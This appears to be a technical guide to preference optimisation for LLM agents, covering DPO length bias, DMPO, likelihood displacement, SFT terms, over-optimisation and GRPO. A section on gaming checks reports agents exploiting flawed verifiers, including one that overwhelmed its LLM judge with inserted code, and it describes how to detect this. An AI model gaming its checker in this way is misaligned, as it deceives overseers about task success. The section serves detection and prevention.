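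Splitting an attempt into individual steps is much less efficient than processing it as one sequence, because the model has to reprocess the history for each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a 20-step attempt takes 20,000 tokens as one sequence but 210,000 as twenty separate sequences.

Many trainers set a maximum length. Zhang and colleagues used 4,000 tokens for MiniWoB and 7,000 for TimeWarp. If software cuts off the excess, the sum omits some actions, most often from the longer attempt in a pair. Choosing which turns to keep is safer. When trained on only two turns from each attempt, Zhang and colleagues' agent solved 38 of 125 MiniWoB tasks, the same number as with full trajectories, and training used 64% less compute.

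### How length affects the comparison

Suppose training has lowered the log-ratio of every step to −0.1 in both preferred and rejected attempts. The log-ratios then total −0.5 for a preferred attempt of 5 steps and −2.0 for a rejected attempt of 20 steps, so their difference, m, is 1.5. With β at 0.5, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.39 and the pair's weight from 0.5 to 0.32, even though the policy has not learned to distinguish the attempts. If the lengths were swapped, m would be −1.5 and the weight would rise to 0.68. Averaging over the steps instead of summing gives −0.1 for both attempts, so m is zero.

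This bias matters because failed attempts are often longer than successful ones, since a lost agent may continue until it runs out of steps. When they are longer, the policy can lower its loss by making everything it writes slightly less likely.

Averaging also changes how much weight the loss gives each step. With sums, the loss for this pair raises the probability of the 5 steps in the short attempt and lowers that of the 20 steps in the long one, with equal weight on every step. With averages, each step in the short attempt has a weight of 1/5 and each step in the long attempt 1/20, so the total weight is the same for both attempts.

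Averaging over steps ignores that a step may contain ten tokens or several hundred. Chen and Yuille divide β by the square root of the longer action's token count. This stops pairs with long actions from dominating the training, but it does not correct for a difference in length within a pair, because both actions have the same divisor.

### The DMPO loss

Shi and colleagues derive a form of length normalisation from a different objective. Their loss is called direct multi-turn preference optimisation (DMPO). The usual objective penalises a policy for choosing differently from the reference in each state, whereas DMPO's objective penalises it for visiting different combinations of state and action. It measures visits with the discounted occupancy

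d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^T) × Σ γ^t × P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t),

where the sum runs over steps 0 to T − 1. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later visits count for less. The fraction in front makes all the occupancies add up to one. The policy should then maximise

average reward under d^π − β × KL(d^π ‖ d^ref).

If the agent could choose any occupancies it liked, the optimum would have the familiar form:

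d*(s, a) = d^ref(s, a) × exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z.

Z is now a sum over all combinations of state and action, so it is a single constant instead of a different number for each page. Solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = β log [d*(s, a) / d^ref(s, a)] + β log Z.

Summing the discounted rewards over an attempt of length T multiplies the constant β log Z by (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). This factor depends on T, so the constants do not cancel between attempts of different lengths. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each attempt's sum by its factor, which leaves one β log Z in each, and the two cancel.

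The occupancies still have to be expressed through the policy. Because a state contains the whole history, the probability of reaching it and taking a given action is the product of the probabilities of all actions and observations up to that point. The observations' probabilities cancel in the ratio. What remains at step t is the sum of the log-ratios of every action from the first to the current one. The first action's log-ratio thus appears in the term for every step, while the last action's appears only once. Collecting the terms gives action t the weight

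φ(t, T) = γ^t × (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T),

and the loss for a pair is

L = −log σ( β Σ φ(t, T⁺) × log-ratio of a⁺ₜ − β Σ φ(t, T⁻) × log-ratio of a⁻ₜ ).

(The paper's displayed formula for the occupancy omits the current action's own probability, but the weights are correct only if it is included.)

With γ at 0.9, the weights in a five-step attempt are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. As γ approaches 0, only the first action counts, and as it approaches 1, the weights become 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

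DMPO does not average the log-ratios, because its weights do not add up to one. At γ = 0.9 they add up to 2.79 for a 5-step attempt and 7.23 for a 20-step attempt. If every log-ratio is −0.1, the two attempts in the earlier example have weighted totals of −0.28 and −0.72, so the bias falls from 1.5 to 0.44. At γ = 0.5 it is only 0.016, because the later steps get very little weight.

The emphasis on early steps is a disadvantage when the decisive mistake comes late. At γ = 0.9, the last action of a 20-step attempt has a weight of 0.015. If an agent does everything right and then buys the wrong product, DMPO puts most of the weight on correct actions.

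### Does the normaliser require a new loss?

When observations are predictable, the normalising term in ordinary DPO can cancel over several turns, contrary to Shi and colleagues' objection. In Rafailov and colleagues' step-by-step derivation, it cancels even between attempts of different lengths, without length normalisation. DMPO's derivation has a length-dependent term because its own objective adds the same constant at every step.

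Random observations do leave a luck term in the DPO sum, but dividing by length would not remove it.

The new constraint also differs less from the usual KL penalty than it appears to. Shi and colleagues motivate it with the idea from imitation learning that a policy which has left the states the expert visited should choose actions that lead back to them. A language-model agent cannot literally do this. After it returns to the right page, its history still contains the wrong click, so its state appears in no demonstration. When states are histories and all attempts have the same length, the penalty on occupancies equals the ordinary KL penalty at each step multiplied by the weights φ, so DMPO applies the usual penalty more strongly to early steps.

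The formula for the optimum may also describe a policy that cannot exist. Suppose the reference policy buys the right shoe half the time after opening a product page. Opening the page earns nothing and buying the right shoe earns 1. With β at 0.5, the formula multiplies the ratio of purchases to page openings by 7.4, so the agent would have to buy the shoe 3.7 times for every time it opened the page. This conflict arises when the reward comes only at the end, as it does in most agent tasks.

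Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum may be unattainable for an arbitrary reward, because each new state contains the previous one. They conclude that, in general, no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in changing multi-turn environments. They call DMPO "a good approximation" and add that it is exact in many cases.

Dividing by length also makes the preference model compare average reward per step rather than total reward. A purchase that earns 0.75 in 5 steps averages 0.15 per step, while one that earns 1 in 20 steps averages 0.05. The normalised model would therefore predict a preference for the first, although a label based on the final reward favours the second.

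The case for length normalisation is therefore practical. Normalising reduces a shortcut that exists during training, before the policy reaches an optimum, and limits the influence of very long failures. Experiments are needed to show whether these benefits outweigh the distortion.

### How DMPO performed

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on the same three simulated environments as ETO. The rejected attempts came from models trained with SFT, and many contained repeated actions or meaningless words. In the clean setting, they removed attempts with these flaws before building pairs. The table shows average rewards for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with the original ETO results from Song and colleagues in the last row.

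| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.631 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| ETO, rerun | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.611 |
| DMPO | 0.701 | 0.724 | 0.617 |
| ETO, original | 0.674 | 0.738 | 0.650 |

DMPO clearly beat the rerun of ETO only on familiar ScienceWorld tasks. Its lead of 0.003 on WebShop is negligible, especially since the researchers searched over nine values of β and ten of γ for DMPO. The original ETO agent scored higher than DMPO on both ScienceWorld tests, but it started from a stronger SFT model on the familiar tasks, so the rerun is the fairer comparison.

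In the noisy setting, the rejected attempts were the ones with repetition and gibberish. This should favour DMPO because DMPO gives little weight to the late steps of a long failed attempt.

| Test | Llama, DPO | Llama, DMPO | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, new | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
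| ALFWorld, familiar | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, new | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO scored higher than plain DPO in eight of the ten comparisons, but mostly by very little. Plain DPO did better on familiar ALFWorld tasks with both models, and its lead of 0.041 with Llama was the largest difference in the table. In ALFWorld's new rooms, DMPO's lead was about one task out of 134.

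Cleaning the data helped more than changing the loss. Removing the noisy attempts raised DMPO's reward with Llama from 0.666 to 0.701 on WebShop and from 0.619 to 0.724 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks. When failed attempts contain loops, it makes sense to filter out those attempts before trying a new loss.

The best evidence for a length correction comes from a test in which Shi and colleagues sorted the noisy ScienceWorld failures into three groups by maximum length, with the same number of pairs in each. As the failures got longer, the Mistral agent trained with DPO got rapidly worse, while the one trained with DMPO held up well. They credit length normalisation for the difference, but DMPO also emphasises early steps, and they did not test a loss that only normalised for length. Their tuning on WebShop suggests that the emphasis matters, since both models did best with a smaller γ on noisy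 data and a larger γ on clean data.

The plain sum remains a sensible default when attempts are complete, failures are clean, and chosen and rejected attempts have similar lengths, because it has better theoretical support. If the rejected attempts are still much longer after filtering, a trainer should test averaging or DMPO against the sum.

### Comparing values of β and learning rates

Published values of β range from 0.5 to less than 0.01, but they multiply different quantities. One way to compare them is by how far the policy must move before a pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27, which happens when β times the difference reaches 1. The last column of the table shows this distance as the change in log-probability per token, for attempts with five actions of 40 tokens each. It assumes that the log-probability of each preferred token rises by the same amount as that of each rejected token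 falls.

| Experiment | β | What β multiplies | Change per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, WebShop and ScienceWorld | 0.1 | Sum over the trajectory | 0.025 |
| Song and colleagues, ALFWorld | 0.5 | Sum over the trajectory | 0.005 |
| Li, Zeng and colleagues (CSO) | 0.5 | Sum over one action | 0.025 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.1 | Average over turns | 0.125 |
| Chen and Yuille | 0.008/√tokens | Sum over one action | 9.9 |

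A β of 0.1 on whole trajectories allows the same change per token here as the 0.5 that Li, Zeng and colleagues used on single actions, because the trajectory has five times as many tokens. If the loss averages over the five turns instead of summing them, a β of 0.1 allows five times as much change. For two attempts of equal length, averaging with a given β is identical to summing with β divided by the number of steps. A trainer who switches from sums to averages should therefore multiply β by the typical number of steps, or the loss will restrain the policy much less than before.

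Chen and Yuille's value is in a different range. A change of 9.9 would make each preferred token about 20,000 times as likely, which is impossible for any token whose probability is already above about 1 in 20,000.

A small β makes the gradient of the DPO loss small. If DPO is the only loss, this matters less because trainers typically use AdamW, which rescales each update by the size of recent gradients. If the loss also contains an SFT term, β determines the balance between the two terms. Chen and Yuille estimate that their preference term starts out about ten times weaker than their SFT term. Copying their β without the SFT term would produce a very different training run.

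Learning rates are also hard to transfer. Song and colleagues used 0.000001, and Xiong and colleagues needed less than half that. Zhang and colleagues used 0.00005 on MiniWoB and 0.0001 on TimeWarp, which is 50 to 100 times Song and colleagues' rate. But they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model, trains small matrices added to it, and usually requires a higher learning rate. They also made only one pass over each new pair, whereas ETO makes three passes over the whole set. Anyone adopting a published setting should copy the β, the way of combining log-ratios, the learning rate and the number of passes together.

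## How the training goes wrong and how to detect it

During preference training, the loss can fall steadily while the agent gets worse. The loss measures only how far the policy has separated the preferred and rejected actions in each pair, not how likely the preferred action is or how the agent behaves outside the pairs. Researchers have studied most of the resulting failures in small chat and summarisation models, and only a few in agents.

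### Preferred actions that lose probability

Suppose the SFT model gives a preferred action a log-probability of −10 and a rejected one −11, and after some training these become −12 and −20. The log-ratios are then −2 and −9, a difference of 7. With β at 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.40, even though the preferred action is only about a seventh as likely as before. The rejected action is about 8,000 times less likely, and the probability lost by both has shifted to actions outside the pair.

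Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They produced it by training OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

DPO can make the preferred answer less likely when its internal representation is similar to that of the rejected answer. A language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of a vector for the context and a vector for the word. A DPO update moves the context vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's, so whatever the two have in common cancels. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −1) for "Yes". The update then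 moves the context vector in the direction (0, −1), which lowers the score of "Never", leaves that of "No" unchanged and raises that of "Yes". Once "Yes" is more likely than "Never", every further update makes "No" less likely.

For longer texts, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the vectors that the network computes before writing each token:

similarity = (sum of vectors for a⁺) · (sum of vectors for a⁻) − ‖sum of vectors for a⁺‖².

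When models were trained on separate groups of 512 chat pairs with different scores, the preferred answers' probability fell further as the score increased, and rose in the lowest-scoring group. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not help predict these changes. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer, as it often is in agent data. Step-level pairs can also be very similar, for example when two calls to the same tool differ in one argument.

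Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace part of the fall in preferred answers' probability to the KL penalty. This penalty adds up t log t over all answers, weighted by their reference probabilities, where t is an answer's probability divided by its reference probability. But the same DPO loss follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the answers in the preference pairs. Since t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, about 0.37, that objective favours making those answers less likely. If some answer outside the pairs has at least as high a reward, the optimum leaves every answer in the pairs, including the preferred one, with at most 37% of its reference probability. The proof concerns an optimum, so it doesn't predict how far these probabilities will fall in a real training run.

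### When the fall matters

Some of the fall is normal when the reference policy comes from SFT on the preferred answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that these answers then resemble samples from the reference policy, so that

average log-ratio of preferred answers ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π).

This average starts at zero and must fall as the policy moves away from its starting point. In experiments on summarisation, quality first improved and then declined as the average fell.

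Razin and colleagues also distinguish harmless from harmful displacement. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability moved to "yes" and to "Yes" with a space in front. A chatbot's user would hardly notice, but software has to parse an agent's actions, and a tool name with the wrong capital letter may match no tool. The risk grows with the length of the action. If each token of a 40-token call is valid with probability 0.99, the whole call is valid 67% of the time. At 0.95 per token, that falls to 13%.

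*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that few answers are correct in mathematics and reasoning, so when training lowers the probability of a correct answer, that probability usually goes to a wrong one. It cites several earlier studies in which DPO lowered scores on such tasks.

Displacement can reverse the behaviour that the pairs are meant to teach. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. When they kept only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar, adjusted for length, the refusal rate rose instead. Agent datasets that pair two failures or two successes probably carry the same risk, so a trainer who sees displacement should check those pairs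 first.

### Adding an SFT term

The usual remedy is to add an SFT loss on the preferred side:

L = L_DPO − α × log π(a⁺ | s).

In the example, the DPO loss fell by 0.29 while the preferred action's log-probability fell by 2. With α above about 0.15, the same change would raise the total loss, so training would no longer favour it.

The best evidence from agents comes from Agentic-DPO, whose accuracy on StableToolBench fell from 90.9% to 72.5% when Chen and Yuille removed the SFT term. The same 2-billion-parameter model reached 83.4% with reformatted SFT alone, so preference training without the SFT term was worse than no preference training. The Gemma model shows the same pattern, with 62.5% against 72.4%. The experiment measured accuracy, not the probability of the demonstrated actions, so displacement is a likely but unproven explanation.

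Chen and Yuille also show that the two terms don't conflict at the start. If the rejected action is a random sample from the reference policy, then on average the first DPO update moves each action's score in the same direction as SFT, but by β/2 times as much. The terms diverge later, as the DPO weight shrinks on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly while the SFT weight stays constant.

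Published values of α are hard to compare because their effect depends on whether the SFT loss is averaged or summed over tokens. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), which trains agents to follow rules, uses 0.3 with β at 0.1. Chen and Yuille use 0.5, and Tajwar and colleagues use 1.0. Tajwar and colleagues average the SFT loss over all the tokens the agent wrote, so for a 200-token attempt, their weight of 1.0 equals a weight of 0.005 on the sum. A DPO loss with β at 0.1 starts with a weight of 0.05 on each token, which is ten times as much. If the SFT loss is summed instead, a weight of 1.0 is twenty times the starting DPO weight.

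Too large an SFT term turns preference training back into imitation. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, trained a model with half a billion parameters for 100 passes over a small chat dataset. With α at 1, the probability of the preferred answers approached 100%, and the model moved far from the reference policy. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports scores of 4.25 and 8.45 on alignment benchmarks with the SFT term, compared with 9.37 and 16.77 for plain DPO. Many replies are acceptable in chat, so preserving a particular one is less valuable than in agent work. For an agent that needs exact syntax, the SFT term is a sensible default, but its weight needs testing.

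### Changing the loss itself

DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and others introduced in 2024, penalises the policy only when the preferred action falls below its reference probability:

L = −log σ( βm − λ × max(0, −β × log-ratio of a⁺) ),

where m is again the preferred log-ratio minus the rejected one and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Bounded DPO, from Cho and colleagues, instead limits how much the policy can gain by suppressing the rejected action. It replaces that action's probability in the loss with the mixture

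λ × π(a⁻ | s) + (1 − λ) × π_ref(a⁻ | s).

When λ is 0.5, the mixture never falls below half the reference probability, however unlikely the rejected action becomes. The table shows each loss applied to the example.

| Loss | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| DPO with SFT term, α = 0.3 | 3.69 | 4.00 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

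The change counts as a deterioration under all three alternatives. But the policy can still outweigh the DPO-Positive penalty by making the rejected action even less likely. If the rejected action's log-probability fell to −60, the loss would be only 0.02, even though the preferred action would still have a seventh of its original probability. Bounded DPO prevents this. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the preferred action keeps at least 1 − λ of its reference probability as long as the loss never rises during training.

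In Cho and colleagues' tests of instruction following with a 7-billion-parameter model, bounded DPO scored 74.3, DPO with an SFT term 73.5, plain DPO 72.7 and DPO-Positive 72.5. The order was different for school mathematics with the smallest model, where DPO with an SFT term scored lowest (26.9%, against 27.5% for plain DPO and 30.0% for bounded DPO). They ran each setting once, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

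*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) used a loss called APO-zero because its preference pairs differed by as little as one noun phrase. APO-zero scores the preferred and rejected responses separately, so raising the preferred response's score lowers the loss whatever happens to the rejected one. None of these replacement losses has been tested on agents as directly as the SFT term.

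### Learning the format instead of the decision

An agent can write the same tool call as a line of text or as a structured object between tags. If the chosen and rejected actions in a preference pair use different notations, the policy can lower the loss by learning to prefer one notation, without learning which decision is better. Even when both actions use the same notation, the agent may learn to make the better decision only with the tool names and layout it saw in training.

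The visible sign is a high score on standard inputs that drops when the wording changes. Chen and Yuille tested this with nine kinds of changes that don't affect the right decision, such as renaming tools, doubling the prompt's length with redundant text, adding five irrelevant tools or deleting argument descriptions.

Agentic-DPO remedies these problems by showing each decision in several formats, always using the same format for both sides of a pair. For example, one format renames the tool that finds a customer by name and postcode, both in the list of tools and in the action.

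| StableToolBench | Standard inputs (%) | Altered inputs (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 2 billion, with reformatting | 90.9 | 85.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen, 2 billion, without | 88.0 | 76.6 | 11.4 |
| Gemma, 4 billion, with reformatting | 76.5 | 72.8 | 3.7 |
| Gemma, 4 billion, without | 74.4 | 64.0 | 10.4 |

A trainer who looked only at standard inputs would see a loss of 2 or 3 points and might drop the reformatting as unnecessary. The benefit extended to seven kinds of alteration that the training examples did not include, on which the Qwen model still scored 86.9%.

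It is less clear how much of this robustness comes from the preference pairs. The Qwen model trained with reformatted SFT alone scores 81.1% on altered inputs in the main results, but about 61% in the breakdown by type of alteration. Preference training would have added a modest amount if the first figure is right, but a large amount if the second is.

A small gap can also result from a low score on standard inputs. Plain SFT had a gap of only 4.8 points because it scored just 57.1% on those inputs. A more direct check is to write the same correct action in two formats and compare the log-ratios. If they differ as much as those of a good and a bad decision, the policy has learned to favour a format.

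### Results that depend on the random seed

Two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different scores, because the seed changes the order of the examples and the attempts that the agent samples. For example, ETO's 20.9% on τ-bench with the 9-billion-parameter model is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 11.8 points. Scores of 9%, 21% and 33% would give roughly these figures. SFT scored 21.7%, so a single run of ETO could have scored far above or far below it.

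Chen and Yuille blame the high variance of learning from full trajectories. That can't be the whole explanation, because ETO's standard deviation on the same benchmark was only about 2 points with their two smaller models. Agentic-DPO varied by 3.5 points at the largest size. Its SFT term also seems to reduce variation between runs. Removing it raised the standard deviation on StableToolBench from 1.3 to 4.2 points for the Qwen model and from 1.8 to 4.8 for the Gemma model, although three runs give only a rough estimate of spread.

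Instability makes it harder to tell which of two methods is better. If each method's score has a standard deviation of 3.5 points across runs, the difference between single runs has a standard error of about 5 points. With three runs of each, the standard error falls to about 3 points, so a 5-point lead would still be weak evidence. A trainer who can do only one full run can at least repeat a shorter version with other seeds before trusting a new loss or a new set of preference pairs.

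### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In RLHF, the policy can exploit errors in the reward model. Optimising too far against an imperfect score lowers true quality, an effect known as over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using one reward model in place of human judgement and training a second on its labels. They then optimised against the second model and tracked how the first model's score changed.

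DPO has no separate reward model, yet Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. Quality, judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. With weak penalties, the best model often appeared after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The curve

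win rate ≈ d × (a − b log d), with d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref),

fitted the results well, where a and b are constants estimated from the data. It peaks where log d = a/b − 1. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the formula is a convenient description and not a law.

This happens because DPO has no information about behaviour outside its preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues showed this in a small decision tree with a single preference pair, where all three losses moved a substantial share of probability to paths outside the data.

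The DPO loss and the share of pairs that the policy ranked correctly both had little relation to summary quality. Smaller models deteriorated sooner and relied more on simple features such as length. Models trained with IPO were less prone to deterioration, and the largest showed little or none.

Longer training makes the decline easier to see. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same kind of data with β at 0.01 and compared its summaries with those of the original model. The DPO-trained model's summaries won 51.8% of comparisons after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each later pass, so an early fall reliably predicted a larger one.

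Their own loss, SquaredPO, divides β by the ratio t, which strengthens the penalty on an answer as it becomes less likely. Its scores held steady at 50.8%, 50.6% and 51.0%, but these are barely above the 50% that the untrained model would get against itself, so SquaredPO prevented the damage without clearly improving the summaries. One reason may be that it stops learning from a pair early. At β = 0.01, once a rejected answer's log-ratio reaches −6, the loss on the pair is almost zero, while the DPO loss is still 0.66.

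ETO's decline over repeated rounds of agent training fits this pattern. The remedy is to save checkpoints often, starting well before the end of the first pass, and to choose among them by success on held-out tasks. On a small test, an apparent peak may be luck, since the standard error is 5 points with 100 tasks and a success rate near 50%.

### Gaming the check that labels the pairs

An agent can also improve its score by satisfying a faulty check instead of doing the task. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in changing environments, describes a case from online reinforcement learning. The agent learned to insert increasingly complex code into actions meant to write ordinary content. The code overwhelmed the language model judging those actions, which then accepted wrong results. Adding a check on the content's style stopped the exploit.

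The clearest measurements also come from reinforcement learning. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), training with GRPO against a flawed checker raised the share of accepted answers from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same changes. The checker was unusually poor, since even before this training more than half of the answers it accepted were wrong.

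Better judges reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a strong judge that agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time, but during training the panel rejected 15–28% of the criteria for which the judge newly gave credit. Models can exploit step scores too. In *VeriGate* (2026), the score from a process reward model rose rapidly while the share of correct final answers stayed nearly flat, although the prompts were so hard that this share had little chance to rise.

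DPO on a fixed set of pairs is less likely to teach the policy to exploit the check, because the policy can't try out new exploits during training. The risk rises again when each round collects new attempts and labels them with the same check. Suppose 2% of an agent's attempts use a trick that always passes, while the other attempts pass 30% of the time. The trick then makes up 6% of the accepted attempts and none of the rejected ones, so it is on the preferred side of every pair that contains it. If each round reproduced the previous round's accepted attempts, the trick's share would grow to 6%, 18%, 43% and 72% over four rounds.

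The best way to detect an agent exploiting its checker is to compare the checker's scores with those of a judge that plays no part in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) did this for mathematics by sampling 1,000 training questions at every checkpoint and having GPT-4o score the answers. With one fine-tuned checker, the training reward and GPT-4o's scores diverged after about 450 iterations. A trainer who finds an exploit in preference data can relabel those attempts as rejected examples, which teaches the agent to avoid the exploit.

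### What to monitor

Computing the loss already gives the log-probabilities of both sides of each preference pair, so tracking them takes no extra computation. The other measurements need fresh attempts at held-out tasks, which a trainer can collect at each checkpoint. To estimate the KL divergence from the SFT model, the trainer sums log π − log π_SFT over the agent's tokens in each attempt, then averages these sums across attempts.

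The margin, β times the difference between the two log-ratios, is hard to interpret by itself. In *ACPO* (2026), which trained models on images and text, DPO reached a margin of about 27, with +2 from the preferred side and −25 from the rejected side. Two other methods ended with almost the same margin but very different values for the preferred side.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Likely problem | First response |
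|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of preferred side | Keeps falling after the first checkpoints | Displacement | Add an SFT term and remove near-identical pairs |
| Log-probability of rejected side | Plunges while the preferred side stays flat or falls | Suppression instead of learning | Try a bounded loss or fewer updates |
| Margin | Grows while held-out success does not | Over-optimisation | Stop earlier, raise β or try IPO |
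| KL divergence on fresh attempts | Climbs with no gain in success | Drift to behaviour outside the pairs | Return to an earlier checkpoint and collect new pairs |
| Share of actions that parse | Drops and stays down | Displacement or dependence on one format | Strengthen the SFT term and vary the formats |
| Trajectory length | Moves steadily in one direction without a gain in success | A length shortcut or a gamed check | Read the attempts and balance lengths within pairs |
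| Held-out success, by an independent judge | Falls while the labelling check's pass rate rises | A gamed check | Repair the check and relabel the pairs |

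## Choosing between preference optimisation, imitation of successes and online reinforcement learning

Someone who has an SFT agent and can score its attempts has four main ways to improve it. The agent can imitate its own successes (RFT), train on a fixed set of preference pairs, or train on pairs that the trainer replaces after each round. The fourth way is online reinforcement learning, in which the agent keeps attempting tasks throughout training and learns from each new batch of scores.

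### What each option learns from and costs

| Option | Learns from | New attempts needed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | The agent's own successes | One batch, or one per round | Ignores what went wrong in the failures |
| Fixed pairs | Contrasts between better and worse behaviour | None, or one batch | Lacks states that the agent reaches only after training changes it |
| Refreshed pairs | The same contrasts, from the latest agent | One batch per round | The pairs go stale within each round |
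| Online reinforcement learning | Scores of the current agent's attempts | A batch every update or every few updates | Learns only what the score measures, including its errors |

Collecting new attempts is usually the most time-consuming step. *STEP* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) timed a batch of 256 attempts by a computer-use agent, averaging about 15 turns each. Most of the time was spent waiting for the environment, not running the model. Collecting the complete attempts took about 8.5 times as long as having the model generate all 3,856 actions again in parallel without executing them. Methods such as Agentic-DPO, which samples actions without executing them, avoid waiting for the environment.

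### How GRPO works

Most recent studies of online reinforcement learning for agents use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. GRPO runs the agent several times on the same task and compares each attempt with the group's average, whereas PPO uses a critic to predict how well an attempt will go. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO rather than PPO for a Minecraft agent because GRPO is stable and saves the resources a critic would need.

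Each attempt gets a number called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation.

Suppose an agent tries four times to heat a potato and put it on the counter, and succeeds once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5. The success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.5 = 1.5, and each failure has an advantage of −0.5.

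Every token the agent wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage A. Training then raises the average over tokens of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the agent made the attempt. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, the objective rewards making the successful attempt's tokens more likely until their probabilities have risen by 20%, and making the failures' tokens less likely until theirs have fallen by 20%. The agent then attempts more tasks with its updated policy. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty.

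If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the agent learns nothing from the scores. The same happens if all four succeed, or if four WebShop purchases all earn 0.75 when a better one was available. GRPO compares attempts only with one another, so its advantages don't distinguish four poor attempts at an easy task from four respectable attempts at a hard one. If an agent succeeds 10% of the time, 66% of groups of four have equal results, and 43% of groups of eight do. A trainer who builds preference pairs from the agent's own attempts has the same problem, but can still pair a failure with a demonstration.

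GRPO also shares a weakness with whole-trajectory pairs. It gives every step in an attempt the same advantage, so it lowers the probability of valid steps in failed attempts. Chen, Liu and colleagues compared 100 failed desktop attempts with successful ones by hand. In 78 of the failures, they found sequences of steps identical to those in the successes, and about 39% of the individual steps were valid. GRPO regularly trains on new attempts, which gives these mistaken penalties more chances to average out.

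Long failures can also dominate an update. Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Mass Alignment*, describe an ALFWorld task on which the agent wrote 1,663 tokens in a successful attempt and 6,446 in a failed one that ran to the 50-turn limit. Averaging over tokens gives the failed attempt 79.5% of the weight. They changed GRPO to count each result once and give every attempt equal weight. In single runs, success on ALFWorld rose from 73.4% to 82.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 74.2% to 81.2% for a 3-billion-parameter one. Results on WebShop were mixed, as one would expect if successful and failed attempts there have similar lengths.

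### Comparisons by developers of preference methods

Song and colleagues compared ETO with RFT and PPO in 2024. All the methods started from the same Llama-2-7B-Chat agent after SFT. The table gives average rewards out of 100.

| Test | SFT | RFT | PPO | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.1 | 63.6 | 64.2 | 67.4 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar | 67.4 | 71.6 | 59.4 | 73.8 |
| ScienceWorld, new | 53.0 | 54.3 | 51.7 | 65.0 |
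| ALFWorld, familiar | 60.0 | 62.9 | 22.1 | 68.6 |
| ALFWorld, new | 67.2 | 66.4 | 29.1 | 72.4 |

This version of RFT trained on the agent's successes as well as the original demonstrations. It helped on familiar ScienceWorld tasks but did little for new ones, where ETO scored 10.7 points higher. This supports Song and colleagues' argument that the agent's failures contain useful information.

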